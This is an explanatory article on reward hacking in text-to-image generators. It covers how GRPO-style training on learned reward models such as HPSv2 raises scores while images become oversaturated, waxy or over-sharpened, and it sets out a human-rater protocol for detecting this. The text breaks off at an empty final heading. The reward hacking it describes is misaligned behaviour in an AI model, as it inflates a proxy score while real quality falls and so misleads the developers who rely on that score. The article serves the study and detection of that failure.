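# Asking human raters to pick the most over-processed image: a test for reward hacking in image generators

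## Why a higher reward score needs a human check

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further to raise an automatic score that stands in for human taste. This usually raises the score but does not always improve the pictures. They may have garish colours, for instance, and still score higher than before. Researchers call this reward hacking. One way to catch it is to show people several images made from the same prompt and ask which looks most over-processed, meaning edited too heavily.

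### How a generator learns from a score

The score comes from a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. Some reward models check one narrow thing, such as whether the requested words appear legibly in the picture. Others predict which images people will prefer. Developers build these by collecting human votes on pairs of images, then training the program so that the winning image tends to get the higher number. PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) are two widely used examples. The vote collections have grown large. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare two images without knowing which generator made which.

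The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came to images from language models. Its first successful image version, Flow-GRPO, set off a rush of work: Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025. One training step goes like this:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, often eight or more. It builds each image by removing noise in small steps, and Flow-GRPO adds some randomness along the way so that the images differ.
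2. The reward model scores every image in the group.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The resulting number is the image's advantage. Above-average images have a positive one.
4. The program adjusts the generator so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one update can do, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from the base model.

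The program repeats this over thousands of prompts, and no person looks at the pictures during training. It periodically saves a copy of the generator, called a training checkpoint. A reward-optimised model is one of these checkpoints, and the choice of checkpoint matters because a generator can be better than its base model early in training and worse later.

### The score and the judgment it stands for

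The reward model gives an image a score $r$, and $r^*$ is how good people would judge that image to be. Anyone with the model can compute $r$, but no one can observe $r^*$ directly, even by asking people to vote. A vote shows only which of two images someone prefers, and *UBP2* (2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same set of votes equally well.

Reward hacking is a rise in average $r$ that comes from exploiting the reward model's errors while average $r^*$ stays put or falls. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter formal version. With $J(\pi, r)$ for the average $r$ of the images that generator $\pi$ makes, a reward is hackable if

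$$J(\pi, r^*) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r^*) \quad \text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximises } J(\pi, r).$$

The inequality means that some generator with the highest possible score makes worse pictures than the base model. It describes the end point of optimisation, so a run that stops early can still improve the pictures even if the reward is hackable.

The reward model learned from human votes, but imperfectly, so $r$ and $r^*$ can differ. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that HPS agreed with human choices 72.88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used a harder task with 202 pairs in which one image had a visible artifact and the other had none. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of them, which is close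 to chance.

A reward model's random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but mistakes in a consistent direction add up. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that both PickScore and HPS favour oversaturated colours.

Optimisation then makes the leaning errors count for more. Take the version of training that penalises drift from the base model, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. He and colleagues start from a known result: the best generator under this objective produces image $x$ with probability proportional to

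$$\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

The penalty slows the model's drift from the base model but doesn't correct the reward's ranking of images. Suppose the base model is equally likely to make two images, and the worse one scores 0.02 higher. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.01, the worse image ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as common as the better one.

A reward model can also look sound on the base model's output and still fail later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a generator produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. At those probabilities, reward and acceptability rise together. But the rare third output earns the highest reward because of the spurious feature, so strong optimisation shifts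 probability onto it. For an image generator, the equivalent could be a lurid picture that the base model almost never makes. He et al. make the general point that a learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, and training the generator can move its outputs well outside that region.

### A run in which the score kept rising

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe a training run in which the reward score rose while the images got worse. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using eight images per prompt and HPSv2 as the reward. Around step 160, the images began to collapse into severe oversaturation, but the HPSv2 score kept rising with no visible change in its curve.

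The researchers also trained the same base model with the same method but a different reward model, UnifiedReward. The reward score rose again, but this time the images grew unnaturally dark. The kind of damage therefore seems to depend on the reward model's biases.

Other automatic scores for the HPSv2 run were mixed. The last three measures in this table are held-out evaluators, meaning automatic scorers that were not used in the training reward.

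| Measure | Base model | After HPSv2 training |
|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.90 | 75.20 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |

Scores fell on UniGenBench and GenEval, which test whether the image contains what the prompt described. Scores rose slightly on all three held-out evaluators, which are meant to measure how good an image looks. A developer who relied on those three would have reported an improvement. They may miss some of the same flaws as HPSv2 because PickScore and HPSv2 both adapt an older image-and-text network called CLIP, and the aesthetic score is computed from CLIP's features.

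People discovered the oversaturation by looking at the images. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with samples, so readers can see the defect clearly but cannot tell how often it occurs.

The step number applies only to this run. Hong and colleagues also got vivid, oversaturated images when they trained a different generator, Janus-Pro, on HPS, but in their run the other measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Newer generators and much more voting data have not removed the problem. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept increasing while quality levelled off and then declined. They also trained it on their own reward model, built from five million votes, but an AI judge preferred even the best checkpoint to the base model in only 50.7% of comparisons.

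The same group got a much better result by adding rewards for following the prompt and cancelling any positive preference reward when a detector found a known exploit. Their final version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points over the base model in blind votes on Arena, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. So training on a reward can produce images that people like more, but the reward also went up in cases where raters found the base model's image quality higher, such as one that Mao and colleagues report.

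### How tiny gaps become large pushes

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to step 3 of the training loop, the division by the standard deviation. In their account, which they call "illusory advantage", the trouble starts when the images in a group look much alike. That is easy to believe of their own run, where all eight images for a prompt began from the same noise. Similar images get nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by a tiny number turns small gaps into large advantages. For image $i$ the calculation is

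$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Here it is for two invented groups of four images. The scores in the first group are nearly tied, and every gap between scores in the second is a hundred times as wide.

| Image | Score, close group | Score, wide group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.11 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
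| 4 | 0.315 | 0.61 | +1.60 |

The close group has a mean of 0.312 and a standard deviation of about 0.0019, while the wide group has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two groups indistinguishable, so image 4 gets the same push whether its score was 0.3 or 0.003 above the average.

Suppose that image 4 in the close group leads only because its colours are slightly stronger, and that HPSv2 gives strong colour slightly too high a score. The update makes strong colour more likely, so the next group comes out slightly more saturated. The scores bunch together again, and the most saturated image again leads by a few thousandths, which the division restores to full size. Without the division, the push would shrink along with the gap instead of staying large when the scores are almost equal.

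HPSv2 scores were more tightly bunched within a group than UnifiedReward scores, and the HPSv2 run went wrong earlier, as the account predicts, though this compares only two reward models. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved text generators when the reward was noisy and finely graded, but made little difference when it was sparse and noise-free. For images, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that the division can greatly overstate advantages and that adjusting it could lower the risk of reward hacking.

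Wang and colleagues' control experiment is harder to interpret. They kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it outscored. The drift into darkness eased substantially. They take this as support for their account, since the reward model had not changed. But win rates still give near-tied images large advantages. Four images with four different scores always have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, even if the scores differ by only a thousandth, and the division turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The win rate does remove any extra credit for a large lead, which is why image 4's advantage drops from 1.60 to 1.34. The experiment is therefore good evidence that maximising raw scores does harm, but weaker evidence that magnified gaps are the reason.

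They cannot be the only reason, because Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, describe similar damage under FlowDPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse images and never divides by a group's standard deviation. Han and Liao's team blame updates that push the generator's output outside the range of images the base model had learned to make. Ba and colleagues blame weak reward models, and training that aims at one target score for every prompt when some prompts can reach much higher scores than others. These causes could easily operate together. None of them has to show up in the reward curve, so developers need people to look at the images to find out whether they have got worse.

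### Asking people instead

In the human test, a rater sees several images made from the same prompt, usually one from each model under comparison, and picks the one that looks the most over-processed. The test repeats this over many prompts and raters. A model's hacking rate is the share of trials in which raters picked its image.

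## Setting up the question and the images

No published study appears to have asked raters to pick the most over-processed image in a set and then reported how often they picked each model's images. A few studies have come close, and other researchers have tried out most parts of the test.

### The closest published questions

Mao and colleagues set out to reduce reward hacking under PickScore and other rewards, so their human evaluation is a natural place to look for the question. They showed experts two images from different models and asked them to choose the better one for image quality, for aesthetics and for match with the prompt. The study had 100 questions in ten groups. Twelve experts worked on each group and three answered each question independently, which gave 300 sets of answers. After PickScore training, the experts preferred the image quality of Mao and colleagues' method to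 Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. This is a clear preference, but the result doesn't show why an expert rejected a Flow-GRPO image, which could have been for its garish colours or for a malformed hand.

The question in *ProxySearch* (2026) is closer in wording. The paper presents a way to search for a good image without retraining the generator, used here to give pictures a certain look, such as bright or dark. Annotators saw one image generated with the look and another that the researchers had edited to imitate it. They knew that one of the two was edited and had to say which looked like the genuine unedited photograph. They chose the ProxySearch image in 84.2% of 400 judgments, so they took it for the edited one in the other 15.8%, which is comparable to a hacking rate measured with two images. People can evidently spot heavy editing when asked about it directly. But this question had a right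 answer, because one image in each pair had been edited. Raters may agree less about a reward-optimised model's pictures, which only look edited.

In a third study, *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026), raters compared images separately on prompt fidelity, quality and artifact-free realism, with 1,500 blinded ratings for each. The new model's win rates reached 78%, 77% and 81%. Such similar rates could mean that the model was better in all three ways, or that raters formed one impression and reported it three times. The second possibility is a good reason to ask about over-processing by itself, before asking which image is better.

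### Wording the question and choosing prompts

Researchers could ask raters, "These images all come from the same description. Which one looks the most over-processed, as if someone had edited it too heavily?"

Asking for the most over-processed image is narrower than asking for the worst one. An image can be the worst of three because it leaves out a dog the prompt mentioned, which isn't a processing problem. Broader questions mix the two kinds of fault. *COMFYCLAW* (2026), for example, had people rate single images from 1 to 5 on a scale that combined prompt match, aesthetics and technical quality. An image could get a 2 for notable misalignment or for notable quality problems, and no one could tell from the score which it was. Raters in the over-processing test therefore need an instruction to ignore missing objects. Whether to also give them a list of artifacts to look for is a separate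 decision, because a list changes what people notice.

Raters should still see the prompt so that they don't have to guess whether the user wanted strong colour, which suits a neon sign but not a foggy field. The alternative is to leave out every prompt that asks for a stylised or heavily edited look. That would make the answers easier to interpret, but the test would cover fewer of the things people use generators for.

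A reward's bias is easier to see when the prompt asks for the opposite of what the reward favours. *MIRA* (2025) shows this using brightness as the reward and a prompt that asks for a black animal. After 50 optimisation steps, an existing method called DNO had turned the picture white and unrealistic. For a reward that favours saturated colour, the matching prompts would describe fog, overcast streets or faded cloth. Using only such prompts would exaggerate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, so a sensible set also includes ordinary prompts, with separate results for each kind.

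Someone has to sort the prompts before any images exist, or the results could influence the sorting. For their reward, Ban and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label each prompt's intent as strict, neutral or open. Two of the researchers checked its reliability by labelling 400 prompts by hand, and the classifier matched the human label on 311 of them (78%). Agreement was 89.5% when the only distinction was between strict and everything else. Two coarse groups are probably enough for a rating study too.

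### Which models to show

Every trial should include an image from the base model. Without one, raters can identify which trained model's image looks most heavily edited, but they can't tell whether training made the images worse.

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared three trained versions of the same generator but left out the base model. Eight evaluators, who did not know which method had made which image, judged pictures from a pool of 30 prompts. The new method got 51.4% of the preferences, and its two rivals got 29.4% and 19.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that the reward gains were not merely over-optimisation. The results can't support that conclusion, because all three versions could have been worse than the base model and still received the same shares.

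The base model also has to run at a fair setting. Most generators have a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* reports that, without guidance, the base model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium dropped from 0.279 to 0.204 on HPSv2.1 and from 0.85 to −0.58 on ImageReward. Nearly any training would look good next to the unguided version. Too much guidance, however, can oversaturate images even without reward training. Using the same scale for every model isn't always fair either, because that study ran its trained models with guidance effectively off. It is better to run each model as its developers intend people to use it, and to publish the setting.

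Published studies have shown raters two, three or four candidates at once. A single pick from four images establishes that the chosen one looks more processed than each of the other three, which settles three of the six possible pairs but leaves the order of the rest unknown. A pick from three images settles two of the three pairs. Larger sets also leave less room on the screen for each image and lower the baseline for each model's rate, since random picking gives each model 33% with three candidates and 25% with four.

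Three images per trial is a reasonable default: one from the base model and one from each of two trained models. A team with five trained models could rotate them through the trials in pairs, always next to the base model. Each of the ten possible pairs would then appear in a tenth of the trials. Two checkpoints from the same training run are best kept in separate trials. They tend to have the same defects, so raters would split their picks between them, and each would seem less over-processed than it is.

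### Which checkpoint, and why at equal reward

The choice of checkpoints can determine which method's images raters pick as the most over-processed. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), image quality peaked at around 200 epochs of training, after which the colours grew steadily more saturated. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes competing methods whose images deteriorated quickly from about the middle of training. If a developer compares the best checkpoint of a new method with the last checkpoint of an old one, the old one will look over-processed, but the difference may have little to do with the methods.

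Comparing models at equal reward removes much of this problem. Suppose models A and B have the same average score on the reward they trained on, and put the score $r$ and people's judgment $r^*$ on a common scale. Then

$$J(\pi_A, r - r^*) - J(\pi_B, r - r^*) = J(\pi_B, r^*) - J(\pi_A, r^*).$$

The left side is how much more of A's score than B's comes from the reward model's errors. The right side is how much better people would judge B's images to be than A's. The two sides are equal when A and B have the same score, so if people judge A's images to be worse, A got more of its score by exploiting the reward model. When the scores differ, the equation gains a term for that difference, and human judgments alone can't separate it from the difference in errors.

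The best human evidence on this comes from *GDRO*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to write legible text in images. The reward came from a text-recognition program and had a maximum of 1.0. They compared their own method, GDRO, which reached an average reward of 0.87, with the base model and two checkpoints of Flow-GRPO, one also at 0.87 and a later one at 0.95. Twenty-one people saw groups of four images, one from each model, and picked a winner separately for text accuracy, prompt alignment and quality. They could also declare a tie among the trained models. The reported percentages are consistent with 420 answers to each question, or 20 groups per person.

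| Model and average reward | Quality | Alignment | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDRO, 0.87 | 33.81% | 33.10% | 5.48% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 17.86% | 16.90% | 3.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 8.09% | 9.52% | 6.19% |
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 33.10% | 26.67% | 1.90% |
| Tie among trained models | 7.14% | 13.81% | 82.62% |

At the same reward, GDRO won on quality nearly twice as often as Flow-GRPO. The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints probably took some votes from each other, but their combined share was 25.95%, well below GDRO's. The later Flow-GRPO checkpoint had a clearly higher reward, yet in more than four-fifths of the answers people saw no winner on text among the trained models, and its quality share was less than half that of the earlier checkpoint. Comparing only GDRO at 0.87 with Flow-GRPO at 0.95 would not have shown how much of the gap came from the method and how much from the extra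 optimisation.

Other researchers compare methods at equal reward using automatic measures. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their method with others that use the standard penalty for drifting from the base model. At equal reward, their method drifted up to 12% less and its images were up to 29% more varied. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) used a reward for images that lose little when saved as JPEG files. Fine texture is hard to compress, so a generator can raise this reward by smoothing it away. The paper compared images from trained models whose compression errors differed by at most 4%, and the new method kept more detail in the subject. These images were selected examples, so they can't show how often the difference appears.

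Comparing models with unequal reward scores can still be informative. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), people preferred the new method's image quality to that of a method called DanceGRPO in 69.35% of comparisons, but the new method also had slightly lower reward scores. It may be less prone to reward hacking, or it may simply have optimized the reward less. This ambiguity largely disappears when the preferred model has the higher score. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models*, the new model scored 0.390 on HPSv2.1 against 0.358 for a rival method, ReFL, and raters still preferred it in up to 63% of blinded comparisons.

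To match two models, a team saves checkpoints often during training and scores each one on a set of prompts that the raters will never see. It then picks a target reward that both models reach and uses each model's first checkpoint to reach it. Generating several images per prompt makes the average scores less noisy. The remaining gap between the two models' scores should be small relative to the gain over the base model, not just relative to the score itself. On HPSv2.1, for instance, one trained model in the self-distillation study scored 0.336, against 0.279 for the guided base model. A 4% tolerance on 0.336 is about 0.013, which is nearly a quarter of the 0.057 gain.

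If the target reward is low, the models may not have begun to hack yet, and the test would then show little difference between methods that diverge badly later. Testing at two target rewards is better than testing at one, as the pair of Flow-GRPO checkpoints shows. Matching checkpoints by reward makes no sense when the two models were trained on different rewards, because a point on one scale has no equivalent on the other. The team can then only compare each model with the base model. Someone deciding which finished model to release needs to test the checkpoints they would release, whatever the scores.

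Images matched exactly on reward can still differ in what the reward is meant to measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues show a picture whose lettering is correct to a human reader but so slanted that the text-recognition program scored it 0.50.

### Using the same prompt and seed

A generator starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. If the base model and its trained versions start from the same prompt and seed, their pictures often have a similar layout. The rater can then compare the same face or wall across candidates, rather than comparing a close-up with a landscape. Wang, Chen and colleagues fixed the seed for every prompt and method, partly for fairness and partly to see how far each method had moved from the original generator.

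The likeness can weaken as training goes on, and it doesn't hold between generators with different architectures. A shared seed is still useful in those cases, because a team that fixes its list of prompts and seeds in advance and shows raters every resulting image can't quietly drop the inconvenient ones. Using several seeds per prompt gives a better estimate for each prompt, but for a fixed number of trials it is usually better to use more prompts, since ten images of different subjects reveal more about a model than ten images of one street.

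### What the rater sees

The images should appear in a new random order in each trial. Because the choice is forced, raters who can't decide may default to the first or middle image. If the base model's image were always on the left, it would get all the picks from raters who default to the left. Three images have six possible orders, so it is easy to use each about equally often.

Raters should not see model names or know which result the team hopes for. In *PreviewDiff* (2026), nine raters chose among three methods without seeing the labels or being told the purpose of the work. File names should also omit the model name, because a browser can show them when someone opens an image in a new tab.

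Image size affects which defects raters can find. Oversaturation is still visible in a shrunken image, but loss of fine detail is hidden because shrinking removes fine detail from every candidate. Four images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in a row on a screen 1,920 pixels wide get at most 480 pixels each. That leaves about 22% of the original pixels, and a waxy cheek may look normal. Raters therefore need a way to open each image at full size, and the software should record whether they did. All candidates should appear at the same size and in the same file format, preferably a lossless one. The guideline for *HPSv3* (2025), a later version of the Human Preference Score, told annotators to disregard image size when choosing between two pictures, but making the sizes equal is safer than relying on people to ignore them.

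The remaining choice is whether to allow "none" or "tie", and published studies differ on this. *MIRA* offered a "neither/both" option and counted it as half a win for each side. *PreviewDiff* left ties out because raters would have chosen them very often when judging style. But its method was not designed to improve style, so raters often had no real difference to judge and had to pick one anyway. The text column in the GDRO study shows why a tie option is useful. If those 82.62% had been forced to choose, the trained models would probably have ended up with similar shares, and a reader could not have told whether raters saw no difference or disagreed about which was best.

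A forced choice also makes raters pick an image in every trial, even if all three are fine. A "none" option would fix this, but cautious raters would use it constantly and strict ones hardly ever. The most practical solution is to ask two questions. The rater must first pick the most over-processed image, then answer yes or no to "Does the image you picked actually look over-processed to you?" The first answer gives the hacking rate as defined, and the second shows how often raters picked an image only because the other two looked even cleaner.

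### What other designs can answer

Picking the best image, as in the GDRO study, tells a team which model people would choose. It doesn't identify the model with the most damage, and turning the result upside down doesn't help. Take 100 invented trials with three models:

| Model | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 45 |

Model B makes plain, acceptable pictures, while A and C make some excellent ones and some awful ones, so B looks like a failure in the first column and the safest choice in the second. Asking for the most over-processed image is even more specific, since it excludes pictures that are bad for other reasons. But the GDRO study's three separate questions could show that Flow-GRPO had got worse at prompt alignment as well as quality, which a question about processing would miss.

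Raters can instead look at one image at a time and say yes or no to whether it has a visible problem. This measures the share of a model's pictures that have one. The share does not depend on which other models took part, so it is easier to compare between studies. Researchers have mostly used software for this task. Hong and colleagues started by asking a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" They then used another procedure to rewrite the question automatically so that the model would separate clean images from damaged ones more reliably. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) replaced yes and no with scores from 0 to 5 for unnatural sharpening, irrelevant detail and grid patterns. People can also flag images, but each person has a different threshold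 for what counts as a problem.

The two designs can disagree sharply. Suppose training makes every image a little more saturated than the base model's version, but never enough to look odd alone. Raters might pick the trained model's image nearly every time when they see the two side by side, yet flag almost nothing when they see one image at a time. Both results would be correct, because the comparison detects a small, consistent shift, while flagging measures how often the shift becomes objectionable. Some losses are also invisible in a single image. For example, raters can't tell that training removed the texture of a coat if they never saw the version that had it. Ban and colleagues had the same problem with their automatic detectors, some of which need the base model's image for the same prompt. The yes/no follow-up provides some of the information that flagging would, but only for the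 image the rater picked.

The simplest design is to have one person compare the images. Han and colleagues did this to evaluate ThermoDPO, their method for keeping a generator close to the images its base model can make. One annotator, who was also an author, compared outputs for the first 30 prompts and could declare ties. Using the first 30 was a good decision because it ruled out choosing flattering examples. But an author knows what the method should improve and may recognise its images even without labels. Thirty comparisons are also very few. If one model won 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 49% to 81%. A study like this is a good pilot for checking whether someone who knows what to look for can see a difference, but it can't show whether other people would see it too.

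### An example protocol

Suppose a team has trained the same base model on the same reward with two methods, A and B, and wants to know which method over-processes images more. The numbers below are a starting point for a moderately sized study.

1. Score the saved checkpoints of A and B on 200 validation prompts with five seeds each. Choose a target reward that both reach, and take the earliest checkpoint of each that gets there. Accept a gap of no more than 5% of the gain over the base model.
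2. Write or collect 200 new prompts. Use 120 for ordinary scenes, 40 for close views of skin, hair or fabric, and 40 for fog, shade or muted colours. Fix the groups before making any images.
3. Give each prompt one seed and use it for the base model, A and B. Run each model at its intended guidance setting. Keep every image, at the same resolution and in a lossless format.
4. Recruit 20 raters with no connection to the project. Each does 50 trials and never sees the same prompt twice. Five people then judge each prompt, which makes 1,000 trials. Add a few extra trials with control images, and leave these out of the main count.
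5. Show the prompt above three images of equal size, in random order and without names. Require the rater to open each image at full size before answering.
6. Give this instruction: "These images all come from the same description. Which one looks the most over-processed, as if someone had edited it too heavily? Ignore missing or extra objects. If you are unsure, choose the closest."
7. After the pick, ask: "Does the image you picked actually look over-processed to you?" The rater answers yes or no and cannot go back to change the first answer.
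8. Have a second group of 20 raters see the same images and say which is best overall. Using different people keeps one answer from influencing the other.
9. Store the rater, prompt, seed, image positions, both answers, response time and use of zoom for every trial. Write down the rules for excluding raters before looking at any results.
10. Repeat the test with the final checkpoints of A and B, and report it separately. At the ten cents per image that *COMFYCLAW* paid its annotators, each round of 1,000 over-processing trials would cost about $300, and the preference votes would cost the same again.

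## Telling raters which artifacts to look for

The question in the protocol above describes an over-processed image only as one that looks too heavily edited, so one rater may look for garish colours and another for skin like plastic. Raters are more likely to agree if the instruction describes particular artifacts, meaning visible defects that training can introduce. But raters may also pick a different model's image depending on which artifacts the instruction describes.

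### What each artifact looks like

In an oversaturated image, the colours are stronger than the light in the scene could produce. Skin looks orange, a lawn becomes one flat green, and the folds in a red dress disappear because the red is at full strength everywhere. Raters can check concrete and white shirts, which often pick up a tint. Training on HPS caused oversaturation in the HPSv2 run described earlier and when Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro. Equally strong colours can be appropriate for a sunset, a neon sign or a prompt that asks for pop art.

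Excess contrast removes detail from the darkest and brightest areas. Black hair becomes a solid shape, and cracks in a white wall disappear. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that contrast and saturation rose together in a virtual try-on model, which shows a person from one photo wearing a garment from another. The model's reward was an AI judge's overall score for each image. Midday sun and stage lights also make deep shadows, but those shadows fall on the side away from the light.

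Waxy smoothness is easiest to see on skin and cloth. The pores and weave are gone and the surface may shine like plastic, but the outlines stay crisp. The try-on team got smoothed fabric when the judge marked images pass or fail on a list of criteria. Sometimes the user wants a smooth surface. *GRPO-Guard* includes an example prompt that asks for a "realistic, smooth face". Shallow focus, where the camera keeps only a narrow range of distances sharp, can look similar, but its blur grows with distance from that range, whereas waxy smoothing can affect a cheek right beside a sharp eye.

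Images can also lose texture without looking shiny, so that a knitted jumper looks like plain cloth or a brick wall like a red rectangle. *MIRA* shows loss of detail, along with oversaturation, in images that DNO optimised for an aesthetic score, PickScore or HPSv2. DNO adjusts the random noise behind a single image and leaves the generator unchanged. When the reward favoured small JPEG files, its pictures of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit faded until they were nearly blank. Texture can also be missing for ordinary reasons, such as fog in the scene or a watercolour style.

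Emptied backgrounds are a borderline case. Hong and colleagues saw simpler scenes built around the main object with two rewards that check content: Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. *GRPO-Guard* describes images reduced to their main subjects, such as a dog and a table, with little around them. A prompt for a product photo on white would also produce an empty background. Raters should count an empty background as over-processing only if it looks wiped, for instance if there is a smooth smear where a street should be. A simple scene that looks like an ordinary photograph is a change of content, which this question can't measure.

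Over-sharpening makes hair look wiry and leaves thin bright or dark lines along edges and gritty specks in areas that should be even, such as sky. The specks are high-frequency noise, which changes from one pixel to the next. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2 produced over-detailed, noisy images after it was trained on ImageReward with either of two methods, ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL raised the average reward from 0.170 to 1.290 on one set of prompts, the highest of the five methods compared, but came fourth in human preference. Gravel, frost and film grain can look gritty without over-sharpening. Prompts can also ask for an over-sharpened look, and one of the paper's examples includes "highly detailed", "sharp focus" and "intricate".

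Stripe and grid artifacts repeat at a regular spacing whatever the picture shows. They continue unbroken from a face to the wall behind it, whereas the stripes on a shirt follow its folds. *GRPO-Guard* shows horizontal and vertical stripes in images from DanceGRPO, a training method similar to Flow-GRPO. Window blinds and corduroy can look similar but are harmless. Shrinking an image to fit the screen can also create false stripes, which is another reason to open it at full size.

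Under every reward they tried, Hong and colleagues also found errors in what the generator drew, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. These errors don't make a picture look edited. The protocol's instruction to ignore missing or extra objects doesn't clearly cover a bent racket, so it needs to mention deformed objects too.

### Different rewards leave different marks

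The try-on study gives the clearest evidence because its runs used the same starting model, training method and AI judge (GPT-5-mini), and differed in how they converted the judge's assessment into a number.

| How the judge scored an image | What Ikezogwo and colleagues saw after training |
|---|---|
| One overall score from 0 to 1 | Stronger saturation and contrast |
| Pass or fail on a list of criteria | Blurred garment details, washed-out textures |
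| A written list of errors, converted into a score | Unstable training and an early decline |
| Scores on five aspects, with errors counted but not listed | Altered backgrounds in some images |

The team suggests that smooth cloth passes more of the criteria because it has no fine pattern to get wrong, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The descriptions come from looking through the images, so they don't show how often each kind of damage occurred. Clothing photos are also a narrow subject.

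Hong and colleagues found a similar split with ordinary prompts. HPS produced vivid colour, while the two content rewards produced plain scenes. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO didn't remove the saturation. Mao and colleagues also report different side effects for different rewards. PickScore training tended to reduce image quality, while training on a text-recognition reward slightly reduced aesthetics.

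The stripes are harder to trace to a reward. The DanceGRPO runs used FLUX.1-dev and rewarded either correct objects or legible text. *GRPO-Guard* also used both rewards in Flow-GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it points out the stripes only for DanceGRPO. The stripes could therefore come from the training method or the generator.

All this makes a partial list of artifacts risky. Suppose model H oversaturates and model S smooths, and each trial shows one image from each beside the base model's. Raters told to look for garish colours and harsh contrast will lean towards picking H, while those told to look for plastic skin and missing texture will lean towards S. The wording of the instruction could therefore change which model has the higher hacking rate, even with the same images. The risk is smaller when both models were trained on the same reward, as in the example protocol,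 but it remains if the training method also affects the artifacts.

### How existing reward models score damaged images

A team might hope to avoid the wording problem by letting an existing scorer find the artifacts. Hong and colleagues tested this on the 202 pairs of clean and damaged images mentioned earlier. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the clean image 0.2795 and the damaged one 0.2988. The full results were:

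| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Random scoring of 202 pairs would put the clean image higher between 87 and 115 times in about 95% of tests. HPS and the image-quality scorer DeQA fall inside that range. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, another image-quality scorer, fall below it, so they tended to score the damaged images higher. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave ties, as expected from scorers that check content. When they didn't, the clean image usually scored higher.

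ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer, built on the automatically rewritten question described earlier. It did best, but it had an advantage over scorers built for other purposes because the team had tuned its question on about 200 labelled clean and damaged images.

The test mainly covers deformed objects, so a good result doesn't mean that a scorer detects over-processing. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers on this test, but it was also the reward used to produce the gritty images that Zhang and colleagues describe. Evidently a scorer can penalise a malformed bird and still give high scores to over-sharpened images.

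### Why a list helps and harms

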